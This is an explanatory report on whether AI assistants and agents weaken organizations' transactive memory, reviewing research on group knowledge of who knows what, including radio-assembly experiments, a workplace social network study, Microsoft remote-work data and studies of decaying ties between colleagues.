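# Do AI intermediaries erode organizations' knowledge of who knows what?

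## What is knowledge of who knows what, and why might AI affect it?

People who work together divide knowledge among themselves. One person in a company knows the tax rules, another knows why the old database behaves as it does, and everyone else relies on knowing roughly whom to ask. Psychologists call this a transactive memory system, which consists of a group's division of knowledge, its members' shared knowledge of who knows what, and their ways of drawing on it. People keep that shared knowledge current largely by asking each other questions. Many can now put the same questions to an AI assistant, which answers in ordinary language and can often search a company's documents. Researchers disagree about whether this change erodes what colleagues know of each other's expertise.

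Suppose an engineer at a software company finds that some customers have received two invoices for the same month. A few years ago she would have asked around until she reached Tomas, who looks after the billing code. Tomas tells her that a second invoice appears whenever the system retries a failed payment, and he shows her what to change. She probably gets more from him than this solution. Cross and Sproull (2004), in *More Than an Answer*, found that people who seek information from colleagues can get five things: solutions, referrals to other people or databases, a reformulation of the problem, validation and legitimation. Tomas might send her to the person in finance who handles refunds, or tell her that the double invoice is a symptom of a fault in the payment queue. If he thinks her plan is sound, she goes ahead with more confidence, and she can tell her manager that Tomas agrees,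 which may settle the matter.

Without trying to, she also learns that Tomas knows billing well, is vague on tax, and answers messages after lunch. In the same way, Tomas learns that she is working on invoices, and he may think of her the next time the billing code changes.

Today she types the question into an assistant. It searches the code, old support tickets and the company wiki, and within a minute it returns an explanation and a proposed fix. The fix may be as good as the one Tomas would have given, and he doesn't have to spend his afternoon helping her. The assistant can also provide some of the other help he would have given, such as restating her problem or checking her plan, but it cannot give her his backing. Unless it mentions Tomas, she learns nothing about him, and he doesn't find out that she had a question.

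### Transactive memory

The social psychologist Daniel Wegner and his co-authors Giuliano and Hertel introduced the idea of transactive memory in 1985 to explain how couples share the work of remembering. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) quotes their definition of it as "a combination of individual minds and the communication among them". Because this definition includes communication, a group whose members stop talking loses part of its transactive memory even if nobody forgets anything. In 1987 Wegner extended the idea to groups and connected it with the theory of the "group mind", which had long been out of favor. *Transactive Memory Systems* (Lewis and Herndon, 2011) recounts how researchers have since used the idea to study software developers, air traffic controllers, anesthesia teams and many other working groups.

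In a household, one partner may not know where the candles are but can still find them in a blackout by asking the other. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) compares this with computers that have separate memories but can share what they hold if each keeps a short, up-to-date record of what the others contain. For people, that record is the directory, their beliefs about who knows what. Each person's version differs somewhat from everyone else's.

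Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, names three processes that make the system work:

- Directory updating is learning who knows what. The engineer finds out that Tomas handles billing, or that he has moved to another team.
- Information allocation is passing new information to the person responsible for it. A notice about invoice rules lands in her inbox, and she forwards it to Tomas without studying it herself.
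- Retrieval coordination is working out how to get the information back when someone needs it. Here that means going to Tomas, or to whoever is most likely to know if he is away.

All three depend on the directory. If the engineer wrongly believes that Tomas still handles billing, she wastes questions on him and sends him notices that he no longer reads. His successor, the real specialist, never sees those notices and is less informed as a result. When the directory is right, members can rely on each other for different subjects. Lewis and Herndon describe how this frees members to go deeper into their own subjects, which makes the group's knowledge more varied over time.

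People fill in their directories from several sources. With strangers, they rely on stereotypes about age or sex, which Wegner and colleagues call default settings. Better entries come from agreement, as when one partner takes on the household bills and becomes the one who knows about money. Others come from what people reveal about their interests and past, or from seeing who had access to a piece of news first, longest or most recently. Wegner and colleagues expected directories to be most complete and current in close relationships, because people who depend on each other have many occasions to update them. Experiments with couples and work groups have since tested parts of this account.

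*Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026), a proposal for software that passes knowledge between colleagues' AI assistants, treats updating the directory of who knows what as a maintenance burden. In Sundaresan's view, transactive memory has not scaled beyond small, stable teams mainly because busy people stop updating the directory and it goes stale. Wegner and colleagues see updating as mostly a by-product of people dealing with each other. If updating is a chore, software that takes it over is clearly a gain. But if it is a by-product of contact, it can stop without anyone deciding to stop it, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

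### Three signs of a working system

Researchers cannot easily observe a transactive memory system directly, so most of them rely on signs of one. The usual instrument is a 15-item questionnaire that Kyle Lewis, a management researcher, developed in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field* (2003). Lewis tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 teams of business students working as consultants, and 27 teams from technology companies. It measures three signs: specialization (members hold different knowledge), credibility (they rely on what the others know), and coordination (they combine their knowledge smoothly when they work).

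Lewis and Herndon warn against confusing these signs with the parts of the system. The parts are the knowledge itself, including the directory, and the processes by which members learn, store and retrieve it. If those parts were in place, an observer would expect to see specialization, credibility and coordination together. Lewis and Herndon add that none of the three means much alone. For example, a team might coordinate well because its task is simple, or because everyone on it knows the same things.

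The warning matters more when a team uses AI. An assistant that drafts plans and summarizes meetings could make work run more smoothly, so members might rate their team's coordination higher even though they know less than before about who knows what. Researchers who report only the coordination score could then conclude that the system is healthy when it is weakening.

### The directory and the expertise it points to

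A common short definition of transactive memory is a shared understanding of who knows what. Lewis and Herndon consider this definition incomplete, partly because it leaves out the differing knowledge that makes the understanding useful. For example, if everyone on a team correctly believes that nobody understands billing, they share an accurate understanding of who knows what but still lack the knowledge to fix the invoices.

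A company can therefore lose either the directory or the expertise without losing the other. If Tomas retires and everyone knows that he has left no successor, the expertise is gone but the directory is still correct. If Tomas stays but the company reorganizes around him and hires forty people who have never met him, the expertise is intact but most of the staff cannot find it. If Tomas stays and everyone still sends him billing questions, but he has not touched the code for two years, the directory has become wrong even though nobody has changed their mind about him. A company that has lost expertise has to train or hire someone, whereas one that has lost track of it may only need to introduce people to each other.

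Researchers therefore try to measure the two separately. *Transactive memory in organizational groups* (2003) treats a group's stock of knowledge and the accuracy of its transactive memory as separate quantities. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* defines accuracy as the degree to which members' perceptions of each other's task-related expertise are correct. As a proportion, directory accuracy is the share of people's beliefs about who knows what that are correct. If the engineer holds ten such beliefs and seven are right, her accuracy is 70 percent.

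Accuracy can rise even as a person loses knowledge of who knows what. Suppose an employee forgets seven of her ten beliefs about colleagues' expertise, and the remaining three happen to be correct. Her accuracy rises to 100 percent, although she can now find far fewer people. Asking AI instead of colleagues might have this effect. It helps to measure both how many colleagues' expertise a person can describe and how often the descriptions are correct.

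### What an AI intermediary does with a question

An AI intermediary is an AI assistant or agent that stands between a person with a question and the colleague who could answer it. It can answer the question itself, name a colleague to ask, or relay a colleague's knowledge without the two people meeting.

In the invoice example, the AI answered the question directly. Sundaresan describes assistants that search a company's wikis, code, project trackers and chat systems and combine what they find into one reply. Much of that material began as somebody's knowledge, so the engineer may well be reading Tomas's explanation from last year without his name.

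As an example of referring, *People Skills* (AniBajaj, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, describes software that infers employees' skills from their documents, emails, meetings and job details. Microsoft's Copilot assistant can use the resulting profiles when someone looks for a colleague with the right experience, whether to staff a project or to ask a quick question. The software then partly handles expertise location, which means finding the person who has the knowledge a problem needs, but the conversation is still between two people.

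Hivemind, a proof of concept, is designed to relay knowledge. In Sundaresan's example, Alice is working on a problem with a login system. Her assistant searches the knowledge that Bob's AI tools have stored from his work and finds the reasoning he recorded when he solved the same problem three months earlier. It passes this to Alice and names Bob as the source. The two have never discussed the subject, and Bob does not have to interrupt his own work.

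These differences should matter for the directory because each mode preserves a different part of the original conversation. The table compares each mode with the engineer's visit to Tomas.

| How she gets the answer | What she learns about Tomas | What Tomas learns about her | Does he practice explaining billing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks Tomas directly | What he knows, and how well | That she works on invoices | Yes |
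| AI answers | Nothing, unless it cites him | Nothing | No |
| AI refers her to him | His name at once, the rest when they talk | The same as if she had found him herself | Yes, if she follows the referral |
| AI relays his knowledge | That he knows this, if it names him | Nothing, unless it notifies him | No |

By this reasoning, answering poses the greatest risk to the directory. Referring might improve it, since the assistant can name somebody the engineer would never have found by asking around. Relaying falls between the two, and its effect depends largely on whether the software shows the name of the person whose knowledge it retrieved.

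In practice, answering and referring overlap. An assistant that answers a question and links to a page with Tomas's name on it has also partly referred the engineer to him. And even when the assistant refers her to Tomas directly, she may not remember his name if she expects the assistant to supply it again next time. Wegner saw something similar in people's use of computers generally. He told Bloom, in *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*, that we still have to remember things, but "We're just remembering a different range of things". The engineer might likewise forget what Tomas knows and remember to ask the assistant instead.

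An assistant is an unusual entry in a directory because the relationship tends to run one way. Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 knowledge workers, who described assistants that picked up some of their background during a conversation but lost it when a new one began. The assistants also responded only when asked, whereas a colleague who knows what you work on may come to you with news. Newer tools that keep a memory between sessions, such as the ones Hivemind relies on, could reduce these differences. Where the differences remain, the engineer who stops talking to Tomas loses a source of information that she wouldn't have known to request.

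### The worry in four links

Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Joins the Team!* that software teams keep their transactive memory current by repeatedly consulting each other, and that retrieving knowledge is not enough. If AI becomes an alternative source of expertise, developers may consult each other less, and their awareness of who knows what could erode. A fuller version of this theoretical concern extends to mistakes made by AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as rewriting part of the billing code. That argument has four steps, and any of them could be wrong independently of the others.

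1. Questions move from colleagues to AI. This fails if people mostly give the assistant questions that they used to type into a search engine, or would never have asked anyone.
2. Less contact makes the directory less accurate. People miss the news that Tomas has changed jobs or that someone else has learned billing. This fails if they pick up such news anyway, in meetings or over lunch, or if the assistant itself keeps pointing them to the right colleagues.
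3. Experts become harder to find or lose practice. This fails if a manager or a software directory can still lead people to Tomas, and if his own work keeps him sharp without their questions.
4. Agents' errors pass unnoticed. An agent changes the billing code in a way that looks reasonable and is wrong, and nobody brings it to the person who would have seen the problem. This fails if automated tests catch the error, or if the engineer who gave the agent the task can spot it herself.

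The links do not form a strict chain, because experts can lose practice even when the directory stays accurate. Explaining billing to colleagues helps Tomas stay good at it, so if the questions stop, his skill may fade even though everybody remembers that he is the expert. A junior engineer who would have become the next Tomas by working through such problems may never acquire the skill if he hands them to an agent. Both are cases of deskilling, which is the loss of a skill, or failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it.

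Errors can also get through for reasons unrelated to who knows what. Agents may produce more changes than anyone has time to read, or reviewers may trust the agents too much. So if a company finds a serious mistake in its billing code months late, that alone doesn't show that its directory has decayed. The company would need to know whether someone on the staff could have caught the mistake, and whether the people handling the change knew to ask that person.

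## How do people learn who knows what, and does it improve their work?

If an agent damages the billing code, the company is better off when the person checking the change knows to ask Tomas. Psychologists have tested whether this kind of knowledge helps a group and how people learn it. Their most tightly controlled evidence comes from students who built radios in groups of three. Studies of working groups and of one large financial company are closer to ordinary jobs, but they make it harder to tell what causes what.

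### The radio experiments

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, tested whether people work better together if they have learned the job together. They randomly assigned 90 business undergraduates to 30 same-sex groups of three. The task was to assemble the AM part of a radio from a kit by putting dozens of transistors, resistors and other components in the right places on a circuit board and wiring them together.

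*Training People to Work in Groups* (Moreland, Argote and Krishnan, 1998) describes the procedure. Each student came to two one-hour sessions, a week apart. In the first, an experimenter spent about 15 minutes demonstrating the assembly, gave the students up to 30 minutes to practice, and then pointed out their mistakes. In half of the groups, the three members trained together and practiced on one radio. In the other half, each student trained alone, without knowing who the other members would be.

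A week later, all the students worked in groups, whether they had trained together or alone. Each group had seven minutes to write down everything its members remembered about the procedure. They then put the sheet aside and had up to 30 minutes to build a radio, with cash prizes for the best groups. Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer assembly errors, though they were no faster. Extra practice probably doesn't explain their advantage, because students who trained alone each had a whole radio to work on, while those who trained together shared one.

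The researchers suspected that the students who trained together had learned who was good at what. To check, they filmed the groups at work, and two judges rated the films for three signs of a transactive memory system, similar to those that Lewis's questionnaire later measured. The judges rated whether members remembered different things (one might know where the components went and another the wiring), how smoothly they worked together, and how readily they accepted each other's suggestions. The researchers averaged these ratings into a single index. To test rival explanations, they also measured how motivated the members were, how much they liked each other, and how often they said "we" instead of "I".

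Groups that had trained together scored higher on the transactive memory index. They also said "we" more often, but they were no more motivated and liked each other no better. The researchers then used regression, which predicts one quantity from others, to see what accounted for the better radios. Training method predicted the number of errors when it was the only predictor. When they added the index, the index predicted errors and training method no longer did so reliably. Saying "we" did not account for the difference in the same way.

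The index might partly measure good performance instead of its cause. The judges rated each group while watching it build the same radio whose errors the researchers counted, and a group that is building its radio well will probably look coordinated and trusting. One of the two judges also knew the hypotheses and how each group had trained, which could have biased the ratings.

A second experiment is more convincing on this point because it changed what the members could know about each other. Moreland and colleagues randomly assigned 186 psychology students to groups of three. Some trained together and some apart, as before, and the researchers added two new conditions:

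- Team building: students trained individually and then did a short exercise with their group, writing a quiz that the university could use to assess would-be mentors for new students. They got to know each other but learned nothing about each other's skill with radios.
- Reassignment: students trained in groups, but the experimenters then split them up and put them into new groups. They had experience of building a radio with others, but what they knew about their partners' skills was now useless.

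Neither condition helped. Groups that trained and stayed together remembered more and made fewer errors than groups in the other three conditions, which did about equally well. In a questionnaire, members of the team-building groups reported feeling like a group about as much as those who had trained together. But they built radios no better than groups whose members had trained apart, so feeling like a team was apparently not enough to improve their work.

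The reassigned groups also give a first hint of what happens when people lose the colleagues they know. They lost the advantage of training together but did no worse than people who had never had it. This is only mildly reassuring, because each of these students had seen the whole procedure demonstrated. In a company where people have specialized for years, a departing colleague may take knowledge that nobody else has.

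### A directory on paper

Students who trained together learned about each other's skills and also got used to talking to each other about radios. Either could have helped them a week later. To separate the two explanations, Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000), in *Exploring the Performance Benefits of Group Training*, trained some students apart and then gave them written information about each member's skills. These groups gained much the same benefit as groups that had trained together.

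The table lists the conditions from the radio experiments. Performance here means how well the groups remembered the procedure and how few errors they made.

| How the members prepared | Had they worked with each other before? | Did they know each other's radio skills? | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Trained apart | No | No | Worse |
| Trained apart, then did team building | Yes, on something else | No | Worse |
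| Trained together, then changed groups | No, only with other people | No | Worse |
| Trained apart, then read about each other's skills | No | Yes | About as good as training together |

Performance varies with the third column, not the second. Knowing who was good at what seems to have helped, regardless of how the members found out.

This weakens the second link in the worry about AI, that less contact makes the directory less accurate. If a sheet of paper can replace an hour of shared practice, contact is only one way to fill a directory. An AI assistant that told the engineer about Tomas might do the same job as the sheet, even if the two had never spoken.

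But a company would struggle to match the sheet's advantages. The sheet covered three people and one task, someone had already assessed the skills it described, and the students used it before anything had changed. At the engineer's company, Tomas may change teams, the billing code will change, and next month's problem may need a skill that nobody thought to list. The experiment shows that people can use a good directory that someone gives them, but it doesn't show who would keep one correct for years. Expert-finding software has the same difficulty.

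### Talking, and trying people out

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get a list of their colleagues' skills. *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems* (Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues, 2021) reviews 64 studies of how groups manage without one. It finds that a transactive memory system forms when members communicate about expertise. As the system develops, members communicate more to pass information to the right person and get it back, and what they learn from these exchanges keeps the system up to date. Wegner's account is similar: people update their knowledge of who knows what largely as a by-product of dealing with each other.

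However, Yan and colleagues also concluded that members don't need direct interpersonal communication to develop or use such a system. The two findings are compatible because not all communication is direct conversation. The engineer might learn about Tomas from a sheet like the one in the radio experiment, from a manager's introduction or from a message Tomas sent to somebody else. Yan and colleagues add that a well-developed system does not always lead members to share information well. For example, everyone may know that Tomas understands billing but still forget to tell him about a new invoice rule.

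When team members communicate may matter too. *Knowledge and performance in knowledge-worker teams* (Lewis, 2004) followed 64 teams of MBA students through consulting projects. The results generally supported the prediction that transactive memory would first emerge while a team planned its project, depending on how the team started out, and then mature depending on how and how often its members communicated. A team that skips the early conversations because an assistant has already drafted the plan might therefore miss a good chance to learn who knows what, though Lewis did not test this.

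People can also learn by giving colleagues work and seeing how it turns out. Marjieh, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) studied this with a small game in *Task Allocation in Teams as a Multi-Armed Bandit*. Each participant repeatedly divided three kinds of tasks between themselves and two software teammates: recognizing a blurry image, understanding a noisy voice command and solving an anagram. They had to decide when to stay with a teammate that had done well and when to try one that might be better. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Participants learned from what they saw of their teammates' abilities, and in some cases did as well as the best strategies known.

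The engineer faces the same choice when she decides whether to ask Tomas again or try the new hire on his team. If she always asks Tomas, she never finds out that the new hire understands refunds better. But she gets less feedback than the players did, because she may ask about billing only a few times a year and may not find out for months whether an answer was right. Each time she takes a question to a search engine or an AI instead, she has one less chance to learn which colleague to ask.

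### Do working groups benefit?

The radio groups existed for an hour or two, whereas most people at work stay with the same colleagues for months or years. In *Transactive memory in organizational groups*, Austin therefore studied established work groups in an organization. He found that groups with stronger transactive memory systems were better at meeting their goals, and that both members and outsiders rated them more highly. This was true both for knowledge of members' task skills and for knowledge of their outside contacts.

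Austin combined four measures into a group's score. Two measured the group's total relevant knowledge and how far its members specialized in different things. The other two measured whether members agreed about who knew what (consensus) and whether they were right (accuracy). A group can have consensus without accuracy, as when everyone still sends billing questions to Tomas long after he stopped working on the code. A survey that measured only agreement would miss this.

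Lewis and Herndon report that laboratory and field research since the first radio experiment has consistently linked transactive memory systems to better group performance. The link is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a manager can learn little from this consistency about how much a group would gain from a better directory. It is also unclear from the field studies whether these systems cause the better performance. A group that does well may keep its members for longer, which gives them more time to learn about each other, or a good manager may improve both the group's work and its members' knowledge of who does what.

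How researchers measure transactive memory adds to the uncertainty. Many use questionnaires like Lewis's, in which members rate their own team. If members also rate the team's performance, their general satisfaction with the team can raise both scores and make transactive memory and performance look more closely linked than they are. Outside evaluations of performance, like those Austin used, reduce this problem.

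Moreland and colleagues tested what people know about each other more directly in a third radio experiment, with 78 students. In a questionnaire, group members described each other's strengths and weaknesses at building radios. They also rated and ranked everyone in their group on memory, speed and errors, and guessed how much of the necessary knowledge all members shared. The researchers used the answers to calculate how detailed and accurate the members' beliefs were, and how far the members agreed. Each student then built a radio alone, which showed what each of them could really do. Few employers could arrange such a test, so researchers in companies usually have to compare beliefs about expertise with someone else's judgment or the supposed expert's own report.

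A post by researchers on Social Science Space, a site about social science research, explains that groups discuss information more thoroughly and weigh it better when all their members know who is an expert in what. But groups typically aren't very good at identifying their experts. The researchers expect the most trouble in new groups, in groups whose membership changes, and when a problem calls for knowledge that nobody needed before. Groups that use AI should therefore be compared with groups that have the usual incomplete knowledge of who knows what, not with a perfectly informed team.

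### Choosing whom to ask

Knowing that Tomas understands billing doesn't mean that the engineer will go to him. Borgatti and Cross (2003), in *A Relational View of Information Seeking and Learning in Social Networks*, proposed that four things affect whether one person seeks information from another:

- She knows what he knows. If she has no idea that Tomas looks after the billing code, he will not occur to her.
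- She values it. She may know that he worked on invoices and still doubt that his knowledge applies to her problem.
- She can reach his thinking in time. An expert who replies after two weeks is little use when customers are complaining today.
- Asking him would not cost too much. She may not want to look ignorant or owe him a favor.

Borgatti and Cross tested this model in two organizations, using the second to check the results of the first. Knowing what the other person knew, valuing that knowledge and having access to that person all predicted who sought information from whom, but the burden of asking did not.

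They also examined why people tend to ask those who sit near them. Their results suggest that sitting nearby helps because people learn what their neighbors know and can easily reach them. If so, moving the engineer's desk next to Tomas's would do little good if Tomas wore headphones all day and never talked about his work. In principle, something other than a shared office could provide the same knowledge and access.

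Borgatti and Cross found that the social drawbacks of asking a question hardly affected which colleague people asked. They were studying choices among colleagues, at a time when no alternative could answer like an AI assistant. Those drawbacks might still affect whether people ask a colleague at all, now that they can ask an assistant the same basic question five times without embarrassment.

Their model also shows that a written directory can tell people what a colleague knows without giving them access to that colleague. The sheet in the radio experiment told students what their partners knew, and access was no problem because the partners were sitting at the same table. In a large company, the engineer could read an accurate description of Tomas's skills and still get no answer from him. If she does talk to him, the conversation may improve three of the four conditions, because she learns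 more about what he knows, how useful it is, and when he tends to reply.

This also makes cause and effect hard to separate. People ask colleagues whose expertise they know, but they learn about that expertise partly by asking. If people at a company steadily take more of their questions to AI, they could therefore ask colleagues less, know less about them, and so have less reason to ask them next time. Borgatti and Cross's results fit this loop but don't show that it happens, because people may have other ways to learn about their colleagues.

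### Learning from other people's conversations

One such way is overhearing, as when the engineer learns that Tomas knows billing because she hears him explain it to someone else. Paul Leonardi, who studies communication and technology in organizations, tested whether this works online in a 2015 study of a financial company, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Unexpected Payoffs of Employee "Eavesdropping"* identifies as Discover Financial Services. The company was about to introduce an internal social network, similar to Facebook, where employees could see their colleagues' messages to each other.

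Leonardi compared two groups of employees with similar characteristics. According to Quartz's *Why more companies should encourage their employees to use social media*, one worked in marketing and the other in operations, and only marketing got access to the network. Before it arrived, he asked both groups what and whom their colleagues knew. He measured both groups again after marketing had done a good deal of its routine communication on the network for six months.

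In marketing, people's knowledge of who knew what became 31 percent more accurate. Their knowledge of who knew whom improved by 88 percent in the published study, although Quartz reported 71 percent. Neither improved in operations.

These are relative gains from a low starting point. Quartz reports that Leonardi noted the poor baseline himself and saw people as just catching up. To use made-up numbers, if employees had been right about 20 percent of their colleagues' expertise, a 31 percent improvement would bring them to about 26 percent, so they would still be wrong most of the time. The result is evidence that people can learn from visible messages, but it doesn't mean that the network gave employees an accurate picture of who knew what.

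Leonardi's *Social Media, Knowledge Sharing, and Innovation* (2014), which draws on a field study of a network like this one, argues that onlookers learn in two ways. The content of a message shows what its author knows. If Tomas writes three paragraphs about failed payments, a reader can infer that he understands them. The names on the message show who is in touch with whom. If Tomas sends it to Priya in finance, a reader who needs her expertise but doesn't know her learns that Tomas could introduce them.

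The marketing employees did not need to write much. Quartz reports that they sent an average of one message a week on the network. In a department of forty people, that would still come to more than a thousand messages in six months, all of which everyone in the department could read. If the engineer asks Tomas a question where the department can see it, many people can update their directories at once, whereas only the two of them learn from a private question. By the same reasoning, a company might lose more when a public question moves to a private AI chat than when a private question does.

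When researchers asked the employees whether the network had helped them learn about their coworkers' skills, all of them said no, MIT Sloan Management Review reports, even though they had become much better at identifying people who could help. They had picked up the information in pieces too small to notice. People who cannot tell that they are gaining such knowledge may also be unable to tell that they are losing it, so employees surveyed about AI could sincerely but wrongly say that it has not changed what they know about their colleagues.

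Leonardi's comparison is also limited because he did not assign individuals to the network at random, and he compared only one department with the network to one without it. Comparing marketing with operations helps rule out the effects of changes across the whole company, but not of changes within marketing. If marketing had also reorganized its projects or held more meetings during those six months, its members might have learned more about each other for that reason.

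Visible messages also reveal only the expertise that people write about. Quartz notes that younger employees were generally more skeptical of the network, partly because they did not want their bosses to see what they posted. If they wrote less, their colleagues would have learned less about them. A specialist who solves problems by telephone could remain unknown, while a frequent poster could gain a reputation for knowing more than he does.

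### From a team of three to a company of thousands

A whole company is much larger than the groups in the radio experiments. In a group of three, each person has two others to know about, so the group needs six sets of beliefs. The financial company has 15,000 employees, according to Quartz. If they all tried to keep track of one another, they would need about 225 million sets of beliefs. Each set would have to cover several subjects, and people would have to update it whenever someone learned something new or moved to another job.

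In a large company, an engineer knows a few dozen people fairly well and relies on them to know others. She may never have heard of the refunds specialist, but she knows that her colleague Tomas has worked with finance and can ask him for a name. This is why knowledge of who knows whom, which both Austin and Leonardi measured, may matter more in a large company than in a small team. Relying on other people's contacts also means that one person's mistaken belief can mislead others. If Tomas is the only link to finance and thinks the specialist has left, everyone who relies on him loses access to her.

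Large companies also have aids that the student groups lacked, such as job titles, organization charts and managers who make introductions. With these, people can send a question to the right department even when they know nobody there. These aids help less when the knowledge isn't part of anyone's official job. For example, the person who best understands an old billing fault may now work in sales.

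The effects found in small groups may not be the same size in whole companies. The radio experiments are good evidence that knowing each other's skills helps people who must complete a task together. In a company, knowledge of who knows what is spread across many people who never meet. Losing part of it might do little harm if people can still find the same expert through someone else, but could do much more if the lost connection was the only one between two departments.

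## What happens to this knowledge when people have less direct contact?

In March 2020, offices closed because of COVID-19, and people who had worked a few desks apart had to message each other instead. Researchers have used the closures to study what happens when colleagues stop meeting in person. Other evidence comes from bankers whose working relationships lapsed, groups that lost members, and executives who contacted people they had not spoken to in years. Most of these studies measured contact, so they show whether people lost chances to learn who knows what, but rarely whether they ended up knowing less about it.

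### Microsoft's network after the offices closed

*The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, by Yang, Holtz and colleagues, compared how Microsoft employees worked before and after the company sent everyone home to work in March 2020. The data covered about 61,000 people in the United States from December 2019 to June 2020, according to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?* The data showed how much people used email, instant messages, calls and meetings, but not what anyone wrote or said.

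Much else changed in the same weeks. If an employee stopped talking to the finance department in April, it might have been because she was at home, or because her children's school had closed and she had less time for everyone.

To separate the effect of remote work from that of the pandemic, the researchers used the employees who already worked remotely, who made up 18 percent of the company, according to the University of California, Berkeley's release *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (2021). These employees went through the same pandemic without changing where they worked. The researchers matched them with office workers who had similar roles and time at Microsoft. They then subtracted the change among the already remote employees from the change among the office workers who had just gone home, a method called difference-in-differences.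 As a made-up example, if time with other groups fell by 10 percent among the former office workers and by 4 percent among the already remote employees, remote work would account for the remaining 6 points.

The method assumes that both sets of employees would otherwise have changed in parallel. Matching makes this more plausible but can't guarantee it. For example, someone who had worked from home for years probably already had a desk and a routine, and may have coped better with the spring of 2020 than a colleague who was new to it.

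Remote work reduced the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups by about a quarter. For example, a share of 20 percent would fall to about 15 percent. Employees built more connections inside their own groups, but they added fewer new collaborators overall and dropped fewer old ones.

In that case, the engineer with the invoice problem would hear more from her own team and less from finance. She would probably keep up with what her teammates know, but she might not hear that finance has hired a new refunds specialist.

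Employees also used more email and instant messages, while total hours in meetings and calls fell by about 5 percent. This could matter for the directory because people outside an email exchange don't see it, whereas everyone in Leonardi's marketing department could see their colleagues' messages.

Yang and colleagues also separated the effect of working remotely from the effect of having remote colleagues. For many of the changes, having remote colleagues mattered as much as working remotely oneself. An employee who went back to the office would therefore recover only part of her old contact if the people she used to talk to kept working from home.

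The study did not test what employees believed about each other's expertise, so it provides no direct evidence of how accurate those beliefs were. Employees might have lost a quarter of their time with other groups without knowing any less about them, if most of that time went to status meetings where they learned little. Or the lost conversations might have been the only way they heard about the other groups. The data also end about three months after the offices closed, when most people could still remember whom they used to ask.

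### Why ties between groups end sooner

In *Contingent bridge supervision*, Jannace and Burt (2024) interpret the Microsoft results as showing that strong ties within groups survived while bridges between groups dissolved. Ronald Burt, a sociologist who studies networks in companies, had already found fragile bridges at a large financial organization where nobody had been sent home to work.

*Network Structure of Advantage* (Burt, 2012) used four years of peer reviews from one organization, with 46,231 evaluations of colleagues by analysts and bankers. Each year, employees went through a list of colleagues, marked those they had had frequent and substantive business contact with, and rated what each was like to work with. Burt counted a relationship as decayed if an employee named a colleague one year and not the next.

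Most new relationships decayed within their first year. The rate was 53 percent among pairs who shared at least six mutual contacts and 92 percent among pairs with no mutual contacts, whose relationships Burt treats as bridges.

Burt explains the difference mainly by the effect of mutual contacts on trust. If Tomas ignores the engineer's messages and they have six colleagues in common, she may complain to one of them, and Tomas will probably hear about it. He has a reputation to protect, so he replies. Without shared colleagues, he can ignore her with little risk to his reputation. People also have less reason to trust someone none of their colleagues can vouch for, and are more likely to ask whether the relationship is still worth the effort.

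Bridges between groups also take more work to maintain. *Ties That Last* (Dahlander and McFarland, 2013) cites Burt's argument that people in separate groups have more conflicting interests to negotiate and fewer others to share the work of keeping the collaboration going. For example, finance may want every invoice corrected at once, while the engineers want to wait for the next release. A manager or mutual friend would help settle this within one team, but across two departments it may be left to two people who barely know each other.

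The gap in decay almost disappeared among relationships that had lasted more than three years. Burt takes this to mean that people who know each other well no longer need mutual contacts to trust each other. Selection could also explain part of the narrowing, because the few bridges that survive three years may have been unusually useful from the start.

Because ties decay on this scale, a company always needs new ones to replace them. Microsoft's employees dropped fewer collaborators after going remote, which would offset some of the harm from adding fewer. But if people kept losing bridges at the usual rate and formed fewer new ones, their company would soon have very few left.

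New ties may also need different help from old ones. Dahlander and McFarland followed research collaborations among Stanford faculty for 15 years. They found that strangers started working together when they saw desirable or matching traits in each other, while people who already knew each other kept collaborating because of the quality of their relationship and their past work together. An assistant that recommends Tomas to the engineer as a billing expert could help start a tie, but the two would still need reasons to keep working together.

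### Reputations and the people who repeat them

Burt's study of bankers also shows that colleagues' opinions of someone are more stable when those colleagues are in contact with one another. He measured each banker's reputation as the average rating from colleagues, and checked how well one year's rating predicted the next. When the colleagues who rated a banker were closely connected, the correlation was 0.73, so highly rated bankers usually stayed highly rated. When those colleagues had no connections to one another, it was 0.09, so one year's rating barely predicted the next.

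This suggests that Tomas's colleagues need to talk to each other about him, as well as with him, if people at the company are to keep knowing that he is good at billing. If they stop talking about him, each of them can judge him only from personal experience, and their opinions of him may diverge.

But a stable reputation can be wrong. Burt argues that people choose stories that suit the conversation they are in, so a close group tends to repeat its existing opinion of someone, a risk he calls "ignorant certainty". In Austin's terms for work groups, talking may produce consensus without accuracy. Losing contact could occasionally help if it stops people from repeating an outdated opinion. The bankers' ratings can't show how often this happens, because they measured what colleagues were like to work with, and the organization had no separate test of what those colleagues knew.

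### Engineers who sat near their teammates

The Microsoft data show how much people communicated but not whether they got useful help. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) examines some of the help directly. It studies software engineers at a large American online retailer, where colleagues have to review code before it goes live. Reviewers point out problems and suggest improvements in written comments. The paper covers 174,014 comments on the work of 1,055 engineers from August 2019 to December 2020.

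Before the pandemic, some teams sat in one building. Others were split between two buildings on the same campus, about ten minutes' walk apart, sometimes only because there was no free desk near the team for a new hire. When the offices closed, everyone worked remotely, so engineers whose teams had sat together lost more contact than those whose teams were already split. The researchers compared the two groups before and after the closures, much as Yang and colleagues had done.

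While the offices were open, engineers on teams that sat together received 23.9 percent more comments on each program than engineers on teams that did not. After the closures, the gap shrank to 7.1 percent. Comparing each engineer with her own earlier record, the researchers estimated that losing proximity cut feedback by 18.3 percent, or about one and a half comments per program. Comments from people outside the team did not fall in the same way, so it is unlikely that teams in one building had received more comments only because their projects needed more review.

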